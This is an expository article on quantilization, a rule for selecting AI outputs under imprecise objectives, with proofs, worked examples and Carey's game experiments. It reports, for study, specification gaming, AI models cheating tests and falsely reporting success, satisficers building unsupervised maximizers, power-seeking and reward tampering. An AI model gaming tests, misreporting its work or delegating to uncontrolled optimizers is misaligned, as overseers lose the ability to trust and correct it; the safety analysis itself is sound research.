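# Quantilization as a way to tolerate imprecise objectives in research tasks

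## Background: research objectives that are only roughly right

Quantilization is a rule for choosing among an AI system's possible outputs when nobody fully trusts the score that ranks them. A quantilizer starts from the outputs that a trusted source, such as a group of human researchers, would produce, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of those instead of simply taking the output with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, illustrates the motivation with a system whose sole task is to win money on the stock market and which takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

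People who set an AI system to do research can seldom write down everything they want from it, so the objective they give it is only roughly right. Whether quantilization makes such an objective safe to use depends on how the objective is wrong.

### Checkable and judged research

Some research tasks have an exact test of success. For example, when a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in the language Lean, a program checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of the author's reputation or prose style. Experiment plans, papers, and safety arguments (arguments that an AI system will not cause serious harm) have no such test, so someone has to read them and score them based on their own opinion.

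Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call tasks with clear evaluation criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Fuzziness alone does little harm. Hardly anyone could specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so their judgements make a good score. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues count much of research among these cases. One example they give is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Experts scoring papers in 1880 would probably have marked down one that did without the aether.

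Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. That kind of correction is slow, and researchers need a score now. A common argument among AI researchers, relayed in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, is that even peer reviewers often cannot tell how much an idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only with time. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, may not be able to wait, because the deciding evidence would be a dangerous system misbehaving in use. They measure substitutes instead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but even for these it describes the evaluations as "only proxies for deployment misalignment".

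Current AI systems are also better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that call for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, added judgement tasks to its test suite in November 2026. Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work, but they were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models are weaker at judgement partly because reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a high score, is easier to apply where a program can check the answer than where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

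Objectives are often inexact even when they can be checked automatically. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an AI system repairs a piece of software and a set of tests checks whether the repair works. In March 2026, METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that passed.

Mathematics is a purer case, because a proof that Lean accepts is correct. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, in a statement that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve such problems, but they objected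 that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

For generations, solving famous problems was a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding. A solution usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. When an AI system produces the solution and a company announces it before anyone has isolated the new method, the proof is just as valid, but it is much weaker evidence that understanding has grown or soon will. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests also giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show where each new idea comes from and why the theorem was the right one to pose. But he concedes that their validity is not a yes-or-no matter, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". An objective that rewarded them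 would be closer to what mathematicians want, but meeting it would be a matter of judgment rather than something a proof checker could verify.

Not everyone shares the medallists' view of the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large fraction of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. So even where a machine can determine whether an output is correct, people still disagree about what the output is for, and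 "true value" has to mean value according to a particular person or group.

### Proxy score, true value and hidden cost

Three quantities make this precise. The proxy score *U* of an output is the number that the system has to make high. Its true value *U\** is how good the output really is by the designers' lights, including whatever the score leaves out. The hidden cost *c* is the amount by which the score overstates the value:

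*c* = *U* − *U\**

A report that scores 80 has a hidden cost of 50 if it deserves 30, and zero if it deserves 80. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines true value as *U* + *I*, where *U* is the score and the "implicit reward" *I* covers everything the designers wanted but did not write down. *I* is therefore the negative of the hidden cost.

The standard analysis assumes that *c* is never negative, so a score can overstate an output's value but never understate it. This is a substantial assumption for research. Bowkis and colleagues note that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas. A report defending one of those ideas would have been worth more than its reviewers thought.

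Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. Since *U* = *U\** + *c*, an output can score highly because it is good or because its hidden cost is large, and a search for the highest score doesn't distinguish between the two. If there is a limit to how good the work can be but no limit to how far its score can be inflated, a wide enough search will end in an inflated score. Carey's examples from machine learning include a system that maximized its points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling through a single boost and never finishing the race, and simulated creatures that were selected for walking speed but grew large legs and fell over. In research, an output can get an inflated score by misleading a reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human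 approval concentrates an AI system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also cite figures from spring 2026 for cruder failures on coding tasks with no possible solution, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

### The quantilizer procedure

Quantilization limits how far the system can search for outputs that exploit the score, but it doesn't improve the score itself. The limit comes from a base distribution, *γ*, the probability distribution over outputs from which the system selects. For a research question, *γ* might describe the reports that competent human researchers would write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. The support of *γ* is the set of outputs with nonzero probability. If none of these researchers would ever submit a forged dataset,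 reports with forged data lie outside the support. A report with a statistical slip that one researcher in a thousand would make lies inside it, with a low probability.

With a base distribution and a proxy score in hand, and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1, the procedure is short:

1. Draw a large number of outputs from *γ*.
2. Rank them by proxy score.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*.
4. Return one of those at random, each with the same chance.

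The fraction in step 3 is a fraction of all the draws, including repeats. A report that researchers would often write therefore appears many times and keeps its weight in the final random choice, while a very unusual report appears rarely or never. Carey's formal definition does not use sampling. It gives every output *x* above a threshold score probability *γ*(*x*)/*q*, every output below the threshold zero, and an output exactly at the threshold whatever probability remains. The four steps approximate this rule more closely as the number of draws increases.

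The density ratio of an output is how many times more likely it is under the selection rule than under *γ*. With *q* = 0.1, outputs above the threshold have a ratio of 10 and outputs below it have a ratio of 0. The ratio can never exceed 1/*q*, and Taylor's limit on expected hidden cost depends on this bound. If a rule returns an output outside the support of *γ*, the ratio has no bound, because the rule gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under *γ*.

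At *q* = 1, step 3 discards nothing, so the system simply imitates, returning an ordinary draw from *γ*. As *q* approaches 0, only the highest-scoring outputs remain, and the rule becomes maximization within the support of *γ*. Unrestricted maximization, by contrast, could reach the forged dataset if forging raised the score. Values in between balance the score against the habits of the people whose work *γ* reflects, with a smaller *q* giving the score more weight.

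### An example with 1,000 reports

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new training method makes a language model less likely to state falsehoods. The base distribution is 1,000 equally likely research reports on that question, and a panel of reviewers gives each one a proxy score from 0 to 100.

Ten of the reports have a flaw that readers can't detect from the text. The researchers adjusted the method while looking at the same test questions they then used to report its success. Each of these ten reports has a hidden cost of 100 units, so one with a score of 85 has a true value of −15. It is worse than no report because a developer who relies on it will release a model that is less truthful than it seems. The other 990 reports have accurate scores and a hidden cost of zero.

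The base cost *k* is the expected hidden cost of one random draw from the base distribution. A draw has 10 chances in 1,000 of landing on a flawed report, so

*k* = (10/1,000) × 100 = 1 unit.

The example does not specify where the ten flawed reports fall in the ranking. They may well be concentrated near the top rather than spread evenly, because tuning a method on the test questions makes its results look better, and better-looking results tend to earn higher scores.

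There are three views on what an AI system should do with such a base. Supporters of quantilization argue that the system can select a high-scoring report while the density ratio keeps the expected damage within a known multiple of *k*. Supporters of imitation alone want the system to return an ordinary draw, because they argue that selecting by a faulty score also selects for the faults. A third group accepts selection but would limit it in other ways, such as best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring report from a fixed number of draws.

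The positions differ on four points. The first is which human research outputs could form the base distribution, since the bound is only as good as the work it starts from. The second is how much usefulness is lost by imposing the bound, since a system that stays close to ordinary human reports may seldom produce an extraordinary one. The third is whether a limit on a single choice still holds over a long project with many successive choices. The fourth is whether the limit holds when the base is a model trained on samples of human work instead of the human distribution itself.

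## The case for quantilization: a limit on expected cost

Supporters of quantilization argue that it limits the risk of a bad research report without having to recognise one, because a bad report is at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the human researchers' own work. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) turns this into a guarantee that holds whatever the score leaves out, and proves that no rule with an equally strong guarantee achieves a higher expected score. One of the two main technical obstacles to alignment named in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) is the general problem of designing systems that avoid undesirable behaviour even when the objective does not match what the designers meant.

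Quantilization relies on human work meeting requirements that nobody writes down. Designers who ask for a report may not think to add "do not forge the data", but competent researchers rarely forge data, so a system that stays close to their habits will rarely do it either. Carey's general condition is that any behaviour the designers need but leave out of the score must show up in the demonstrations.

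### Proof of the bound

Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that a *q*-quantilizer returns the output *x*. The proof starts from the cap on the density ratio:

*Q*(*x*) ≤ *γ*(*x*)/*q* for every output *x*.

Outputs above or below the threshold score satisfy this bound by definition, so only an output at the threshold needs checking. The outputs strictly above the threshold have a total base probability of at most *q*, and including the one at the threshold raises the total to at least *q*. Reaching *q* therefore takes at most all of the threshold output's base probability. Dividing by *q* shows that the quantilizer gives that output a probability of at most *γ*(*x*)/*q*.

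The expected hidden cost is the sum, over all outputs, of each output's probability times its cost:

Σ *Q*(*x*) *c*(*x*) ≤ Σ (*γ*(*x*)/*q*) *c*(*x*) = *k*/*q*.

The middle step replaces *Q*(*x*) with something at least as large, which cannot make any term smaller because *c*(*x*) is never negative. The last step uses the definition of the base cost *k*.

Nothing in these lines depends on which outputs carry the hidden cost or what it consists of. The same limit covers forged data, a misleading graph and a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of yet. Subtracting it from the expected score gives a guarantee about what the designers care about:

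expected true value ≥ expected score − *k*/*q*.

The bound holds however badly the designers specified the score, but a worse score makes *k* larger. Suppose a careless panel gives every report 100 points when the average report deserves 40. The base cost is then 60, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 600 points, which is useless on a 100-point scale. Taylor's bound can be useful even if the score is wildly wrong about unusual outputs, as long as it is about right, on average, for ordinary ones.

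### The 1,000 reports

In the example of 1,000 research reports, ten have an undetectable flaw with a hidden cost of 100 units each, so the expected cost under the base distribution is *k* = 1. A 0.1-quantilizer returns each of the 100 highest-scoring reports with probability 1/100, up from 1/1,000 under the base, so its expected cost is at most 1/0.1 = 10 units. It reaches this bound if all ten flawed reports score in the top 100, because it then has a 10/100 chance of returning a report with a cost of 100. If the flawed reports are spread evenly through the ranking, about one is in the top 100 and the expected cost stays at about 1. If none are in the top 100, the expected cost is zero.

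At *q* = 0.01 the quantilizer keeps ten reports, and all ten may be flawed. The bound on expected cost is 100 units, the full cost of a flawed report, so it gives no protection.

The same argument limits the chance of returning a flawed output at all. Give every flawed output a cost of 1 and every other output a cost of 0. The expected cost is now simply the probability of returning a flawed output, and the base cost is the fraction *p* of the base that is flawed. The bound becomes *p*/*q*, and since no probability exceeds 1:

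probability that the selected output is flawed ≤ min(1, *p*/*q*).

A research team can find the smallest *q* it should use by dividing *p* by the chance of a flawed report it will accept. If 1% of the base distribution is flawed and the team accepts a 5% chance, *q* must be at least 0.2.

Choosing *q* also involves the score. Suppose the 1,000 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The guarantee then works out as follows.

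| *q* | Reports kept | Average score | Most that can be flawed | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 75 | 2% | 73 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 10% | 85 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 99 | 50% | 49 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.5 | 100% | −0.5 |

Lowering *q* raises the guarantee at first because the average score climbs quickly while the bound on cost is still small. The guarantee peaks at about 86, near *q* = 0.14. Below that, the average score rises little, but each halving of *q* still doubles the bound on cost. At *q* = 0.02 the guarantee is no better than for an ordinary draw.

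*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proposes a similar compromise for an agent that moves between states of an environment. Some states are corrupt, meaning that they display a high reward although their true reward may be zero. The agent chooses at random among the states whose displayed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes a threshold. The threshold is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states that may be corrupt, so if 1% may be corrupt, it is 0.9. If displayed rewards are spread evenly, a tenth of all states pass, and at most a tenth of those are corrupt. The average true reward of the chosen state is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that picks the state with the highest displayed reward has no such guarantee, because that state may be corrupt and have a true reward of zero.

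A limit on expected cost does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. If a single report with a hidden cost of 1,000 units replaces the ten flawed reports, *k* is still 1. At *q* = 0.01 the bound is still 100 units, but there is now at most a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units. Teams would differ on whether they prefer that risk to a certain loss of 100 units.

### Why no rule offers a better guarantee

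Taylor's second result concerns any selection rule *S*. Let *R* be the highest density ratio that *S* gives to any output. Suppose an adversary knows *S* and wants to make it as costly as possible, but must keep the base cost at *k*.

The adversary should put all the hidden cost on the output *x\** whose ratio is highest, and set

*c*(*x\**) = *k*/*γ*(*x\**).

Every other output has zero cost. An ordinary draw returns *x\** with probability *γ*(*x\**), so the base cost is *k*, as required. The rule *S* returns it with probability *R* × *γ*(*x\**), so its expected cost is *R* × *k*. A rule whose highest ratio is *R* therefore cannot guarantee an expected cost below *Rk*, so a rule that guarantees at most *k*/*q* must keep every ratio at or below 1/*q*.

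For example, a rule that always returns the highest-scoring of the 1,000 reports has a ratio of 1,000 for that report. An adversary can give that report a hidden cost of 1,000 units and the other 999 no hidden cost. The expected cost under the base distribution is then 1, while the rule incurs a cost of 1,000 every time.

This problem is worse for real research outputs, because there are so many possible reports of several thousand words that researchers are extremely unlikely to write any particular one word for word. A rule that always returns one particular text therefore has an enormous density ratio, however ordinary the text looks. Carey shows that this applies to a seemingly cautious compromise that picks the single output with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human work. With a continuous range of outputs, the worst-case loss from that rule has no limit. A quantilizer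 avoids the problem because it spreads its choice over many outputs.

A designer who doesn't know where the hidden costs lie can reason as if an adversary had placed them, without believing that one did. In research, the worst case is more plausible than it sounds. If training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, hidden costs will tend to cluster among the high-scoring options.

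It remains to show that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score among rules that respect the cap. Under the cap, a rule can give each output *x* a probability of at most *γ*(*x*)/*q*, and these probabilities must sum to 1. In the example with *q* = 0.1, each report can get a probability of at most 1/100, so the rule must spread its probability over at least 100 reports.

Suppose a rule gives some probability to the report ranked 300th, which scores 70, while the report ranked 40th, which scores 96, is still below its limit of 1/100. Moving 0.001 of probability from the 300th report to the 40th raises the expected score by 0.001 × 26 = 0.026 and keeps every report within its limit. Such moves can continue until the top 100 reports have probability 1/100 each and the others have none, which is the distribution the 0.1-quantilizer uses.

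So for every *q*, the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all the rules that guarantee an expected hidden cost of at most *k*/*q*. Some quantilizer therefore has the best guaranteed true value, and its *q* depends on *k* and on how quickly scores rise towards the top of the ranking. If every report had the same score, selection could only add risk, and the best choice would be *q* = 1.

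How much this optimality matters is debatable. According to a comment on the forum post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, almost any sensible way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem. Its example is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's outputs drift from the base on average. On this view, the choice of method depends on which worst-case problem most resembles the one at hand. Taylor's problem suits designers who know only the average hidden cost of ordinary work. A team that knew its flawed reports came mostly from one laboratory would do better to discard that laboratory's reports before selecting anything.

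### Delegation to a maximizer

Quantilization is a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any option whose expected score passes some minimum. An old objection to satisficing is that a system can pass the minimum very effectively by building a second system that maximizes. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes this second system as a resource-gathering "minion" that may carry on unsupervised after the original system has reached the minimum.

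Another commenter in the same discussion points out that a satisficer is indifferent between two options that both meet its minimum, so it needs a tie-breaker. The objection depends on the lack of one, because if building a maximizer meets the minimum, the definition of satisficing gives no reason to reject it.

Taylor replies, in MIRI's summary, that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer uses the base distribution to choose among high-scoring actions. The *p*/*q* rule also applies when the flaw is delegation. If human researchers would hand a task over to an unrestricted maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer will do so at most one time in ten thousand, even if handing it over has the highest expected score.

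The reply depends on delegation being bizarre by human standards. That is a fair assumption for a system that picks stocks or designs drugs, but a much weaker one in AI research, where building optimizers is routine. A competent answer to "how should we improve this model?" may well be a plan to train another one by reinforcement learning against an imperfect score. If a fifth of the plans in the base do this, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 or less may return such a plan every time without exceeding its bound. Under Taylor's argument, the quantilizer won't delegate far more often than people do, so if people already delegate carelessly, the base needs fixing.

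### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper also describes a variant for tasks in which the designers want a large effect. The designers require the quantilizer to have low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. MIRI presents this variant as a way to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, reports that he could not follow this passage. The section on targeted impact ends with the same condition as the section before it, so it appears to produce the same algorithm, and Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from. He asked for clarification, but the replies to his post did not settle the question.

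The most natural explanation is that the algorithm is the same and only the meaning of "cost" changes. Suppose the task is to plan a campaign against cancer. A very cautious designer might count every large change in the world as a cost. Good plans would then have a high cost because their success would be a large change, and a base distribution full of them would have a high *k*. A designer who wants targeted impact counts only the effects outside the intended one, such as deaths from other illnesses. The same base distribution may then have a low *k*, and Taylor's theorem still applies because it covers every non-negative cost function.

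On this reading, the variant lets a designer accept more base distributions but doesn't make the quantilizer more powerful. The inequality that limits expected cost also limits any benefit that is never negative, including lives saved. In expectation, a 0.1-quantilizer can save at most ten times as many lives as an ordinary draw from the base. Selection pushes lives saved towards that limit because the score measures them, whereas deaths from other illnesses rise only if high-scoring plans tend to cause them. Jermyn's suspicion that the trade-off between power and safety is inescapable is therefore largely right. Designers can improve the ratio of benefit to harm only when the two are not closely tied in the base.

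### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is a multiple of the harm already in the base, so the designers need a base they trust. A commenter on Jermyn's post says quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, when the imitated source really is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering.

A base that looks neutral doesn't guarantee that harmful options are rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes "retargetable" decision rules, whose choices shift readily when someone changes the goal. It includes quantilization from a uniform base, in which every available option is equally likely, and argues that when most of the available options involve holding on to power, such rules choose power under most goals. If 900 of 1,000 options do so, *p* is 0.9, and even a mild quantilizer with *q* = 0.9 may return one every time.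 Some kinds of harm are rare among random options. Everitt and colleagues suggest that tampering with one's own reward sensors may be one of them, because it can take a very deliberate sequence of actions. But that rarity depends on how many ways there are to tamper, and a designer would have to establish it separately for each kind of harm. With a base of human work, how rare a harm is depends on people's habits instead.

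The base cost also has to be low, and someone has to have grounds for believing that it is. The theorem still holds if a single output is arbitrarily harmful, provided that the output is rare enough for *k* to stay small, but such rarity is hard to confirm by checking samples. If a team examines 1,000 reports from the base and finds no serious flaw, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the base is seriously flawed. By the *p*/*q* rule, the risk is then up to 3% for a 0.1-quantilizer and up to 30% for a 0.01-quantilizer. To reduce the 30% risk to 1%, the team would need about 30,000 reports without a serious flaw, and reviewers able to recognise one. In the running example, the ten bad reports look sound on the page, so a team that only read the reports would estimate *k* as zero.

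Ordinary work can also have a high base cost even when nobody does it badly. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of all published reports eventually send their field in a productive direction and half lead it astray, by large and nearly equal amounts that no reviewer can foresee. The average report is harmless because the gains and losses cancel. But a quantilizer may pick up more of the losses and fewer of the gains, and a bound of 1/*q* times the losses alone would be enormous.

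The forum reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The theoretical argument so far covers only a single choice from a base distribution that the designers can sample directly. It needs to be extended to cover a project made up of many choices, or a base distribution that a model has learned from examples.

The proof's remaining assumption is that hidden cost is never negative. Multiplying the cap on *Q*(*x*) by a negative cost reverses the inequality, so the proof fails at that step. A designer can fix this by redefining *k* as the average size of the score's error in either direction, but then every good idea in the base that the score undervalues loosens the bound.

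## The case for imitation alone

Supporters of imitation doubt the assumption that hidden cost is never negative. A research report can be better or worse than its score, and a system that selects by score may discard reports that are better than their scores. A system that returns an ordinary draw from the base distribution discards nothing, so it keeps the hidden benefits along with the hidden harms.

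Carey makes the argument exact with what he calls the robust reward problem. The designers don't know the implicit reward *I* (the negative of the hidden cost) for any particular output. They know only that the human demonstrations, which form the base distribution, lose at most *k* on average from whatever the score leaves out:

average of *I* over *γ* ≥ −*k*

A selection rule's guarantee is the expected true value it achieves under the worst *I* that meets this condition. Which rule has the best guarantee depends on how high or low a single output's implicit reward can be.

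| What the designers know about *I* | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It has an upper limit, so hidden benefits cannot exceed a known size | A quantilizer |
| It has only a lower limit, so hidden harms cannot exceed a known size | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more |
| It has no limits | Imitation |

### When hidden benefits have an upper limit

Taylor's original theorem sets the upper limit at zero. Carey extends it to any limit, which can be called *b*. Suppose no report is worth more than *b* units above its score, and add *b* to every score. No score now understates a report's value, so the basic bound applies again. But the addition raises the base cost from at most *k* to at most *k* + *b*, and a *q*-quantilizer can multiply that by up to 1/*q*. Taking the added *b* back off gives the result for the original scores:

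expected *I* ≥ *b* − (*k* + *b*)/*q* = −*k*/*q* − *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*

With *k* = 1, *b* = 5 and *q* = 0.1, the limit is −10 − 45 = −55. If hidden benefits were impossible, it would be −10.

A possible benefit of 5 units makes the guarantee 45 units worse because small benefits in many reports can offset large harms in a few, and selection can discard the reports with the benefits. Suppose that a 0.1-quantilizer keeps 100 of the 1,000 reports, each worth 55 units less than its score, and discards the other 900, each worth 5 units more than its score. The average implicit reward in the base is (900 × 5 − 100 × 55)/1,000 = −1, as the designers assumed. An ordinary draw therefore loses 1 unit on average, while every draw from the quantilizer loses 55.

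If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the earlier example, larger possible benefits push the best *q* towards 1.

| Largest hidden benefit (*b*) | Best *q* | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 55 |
| 49 or more | 1 (imitation) | 49 |

Imitation guarantees 49 units in every row. The case for it therefore holds even if hidden benefits are limited. In this example, it's enough that a report's value could exceed the reviewers' estimate by about half the scoring scale.

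### When only hidden harms have a limit

Now suppose that an output's true value can fall at most *m* units below its score but can exceed it by any amount. Maximization then guarantees the highest score minus *m*, while imitation guarantees the average score minus *k*.

A quantilizer that discards any outputs has a worse guarantee than maximization, imitation or both. In the worst case, every output it keeps carries the full harm *m*, while benefits among the discarded outputs keep the base average at −*k*. The quantilizer then gets the average score of the outputs it kept, minus *m*, while maximization gets the highest score minus *m*. With *m* = 20, for example, maximization guarantees 80 units, a 0.1-quantilizer 75 and imitation 49. With *m* = 100, the figures are 0, −5 and 49.

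Carey states this result too strongly. He claims that no rule can guarantee more than the smaller of the two figures, but either maximization or imitation always guarantees the larger one. His proof shows that no rule can guarantee more than the larger figure, which is enough to rule out any advantage for quantilizers.

### When neither has a limit

If hidden harms and benefits can both be of any size, only imitation keeps its guarantee. Any other rule returns some output more often than the base does and another less often. An adversary can put a huge harm on the first output and offset it with a huge benefit on the second. The base average then stays within the designers' assumption, but the rule's expected loss can be as large as the adversary likes.

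Even very mild selection fails this test. Suppose a quantilizer discards only the lowest-scoring of the 1,000 reports, and that report is worth a million units more than its score while each of the others is worth about 1,001 units less. An ordinary draw is then worth its score on average, but the quantilizer always picks a report worth about 1,001 units less than its score.

Imitation keeps its guarantee because the guarantee only restates the designers' assumption. They assumed that an ordinary draw loses at most *k* on average, and imitation returns an ordinary draw. The guarantee doesn't help if they were wrong about *k*, and it allows rare disasters as long as equally rare triumphs balance them.

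The adversary's placement is also rather strange, because it requires high-scoring reports to have less implicit reward than low-scoring ones. If the kept reports have at least as much implicit reward, on average, as the discarded ones, a quantilizer loses at most *k*, just as imitation does. Someone who prefers imitation on these grounds has to believe that the score might be wrong in this direction, or at least be unwilling to assume that it isn't.

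### Hidden harms and benefits in research

In a forum post from February 2019, Carey argued that a fully general, autonomous task is best treated as having no limits in either direction, because ordinary actions can have complicated long-term effects. He found some consolation in imitation still being safe in theory. This would favour projects such as brain emulation, or factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small pieces and imitates human reasoning on each. But he worried that such systems could think faster than people but not much better.

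A single research report is narrower than a fully general task, and some of its hidden effects are limited. A concealed error does almost no harm if nobody uses the report. The damage grows as more people build on the report before somebody catches the error, and it could be severe in a safety test that every developer relies on. Dangerous findings are harder to contain, because if a paper explains how to make a virus spread more easily, readers will still know the method after the paper is retracted.

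Work can also have large benefits that its score misses. In about 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof of what is now called Fermat's Last Theorem, but no room for it. Mathematicians' attempts to prove the theorem helped create algebraic number theory. A panel scoring the note for rigour would have given it close to zero, and a quantilizer using those scores would have discarded it.

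There are two reasons to think that discarding such a remark usually loses less than the remark's eventual value. Another researcher may have the same idea later, in which case the idea is only delayed. And if human researchers go on publishing their own work, readers will still see their side remarks, and will lose them only to the extent that the system's selected reports replace human ones.

Selection makes the remarks rarer only if they are more common among low-scoring reports. If 1% of reports at every score contain one, a quantilizer returns one 1% of the time, as imitation does. Unorthodox ideas may plausibly be more common in low-scoring reports, because reviewers tend to mark them down. This is much less likely for an unexpected pattern in a carefully collected dataset, which is more likely to appear in work that reviewers already rate highly.

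For routine work, such as measuring whether a known training method reduces false statements, it seems reasonable to assume an upper limit on hidden benefit, and a quantilizer with a moderate *q* can offer a better guarantee than imitation. The assumption is hardest to defend for exploratory work, which people fund largely in the hope of results that nobody can score in advance.

### Four conditions for quantilization to be worthwhile

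Carey's 2019 post gives four conditions that a task should meet before quantilization is worth using:

1. Doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor, 1/*q*, is enough for the task.
2. Everything important appears either in the score or in the demonstrations.
3. The system does not make enormous, unseen benefits rarer.
4. Scores rise steeply enough to make it worth departing from imitation.

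The last condition can fail even when hidden benefits are impossible. Suppose the 1,000 scores run from 49 to 51, with *k* = 1. Discarding the lowest tenth raises the average score by 0.1 but raises the limit on hidden cost by 0.11. Discarding more makes the trade-off worse, so imitation is the best choice. Carey thinks this happens with many scores. Quantilization is worthwhile when people fairly often produce outputs that score far above the average. It would suit a research group whose good papers are common and much better than its ordinary ones, but not a group that produces one brilliant paper in 10,000, because a quantilizer would need a tiny *q* to select that paper.

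The third condition matters less if people review outputs before using them. Reviewers who notice that the system keeps discarding something they value can stop it and add that quality to the score. They cannot do this for benefits nobody has recognised, although a team may be willing to give those up for better ordinary work.

Review can also limit harm, but it helps the alternatives to quantilization at least as much, and reliable review weakens the reason for limiting selection at all. If reviewers could ensure that no report had a hidden harm above 20 units, maximization would guarantee 80 units in the 1,000-report example. With the same review, the best quantilizer would guarantee only 70 when hidden benefits can reach 5 units.

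However, reviewers can't stop errors they can't see, and the ten flawed reports in the example look sound. Finding them takes a test that the researchers could not tune against. Anthropic uses one in its work on automated researchers, AI systems that propose ways to fix known faults in a model. Each proposed method has to improve the model on several benchmarks, including one that the automated researcher never sees. For resistance to harmful requests, the visible tests disguise the requests with an adversarial suffix, a role-play persona or a rewording. A method that merely fitted those tests would probably do worse on the hidden benchmark.

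### Carey's experiments with three games

In a 2019 paper, Carey tested whether quantilizers would do well in practice, including where the theory offered no guarantee. He took three standard games and gave the system a proxy score that differed from what he wanted it to achieve.

| Game | Recorded plays | Proxy score | What the designer wanted | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car was at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
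| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay upright and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The "output" here is a whole way of playing, and people supplied the demonstrations. Carey played Mountain Car himself, shared Hopper with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. (His two batches for Hopper, 1,462 and 2,273 plays, add up to 3,735, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

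To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded plays by proxy score, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to copy the player's actions in those plays (behavioural cloning). He trained the imitator the same way on all the plays. The optimizers were reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy score. Carey's method section gives *q* as 0.125 to 0.5, but he reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs of each quantilizer from different random seeds.

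The optimizers got high proxy scores in all three games but did badly at what Carey wanted, and the quantilizers beat them every time. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation. Quantilizers with a larger *q* in that game did about as well as imitation, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

The theory predicted a different pattern. Video Pinball was the only game where the quantilizer had a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only reduce the true value. In Hopper and Mountain Car, the implicit reward was unbounded, so only imitation had a guarantee.

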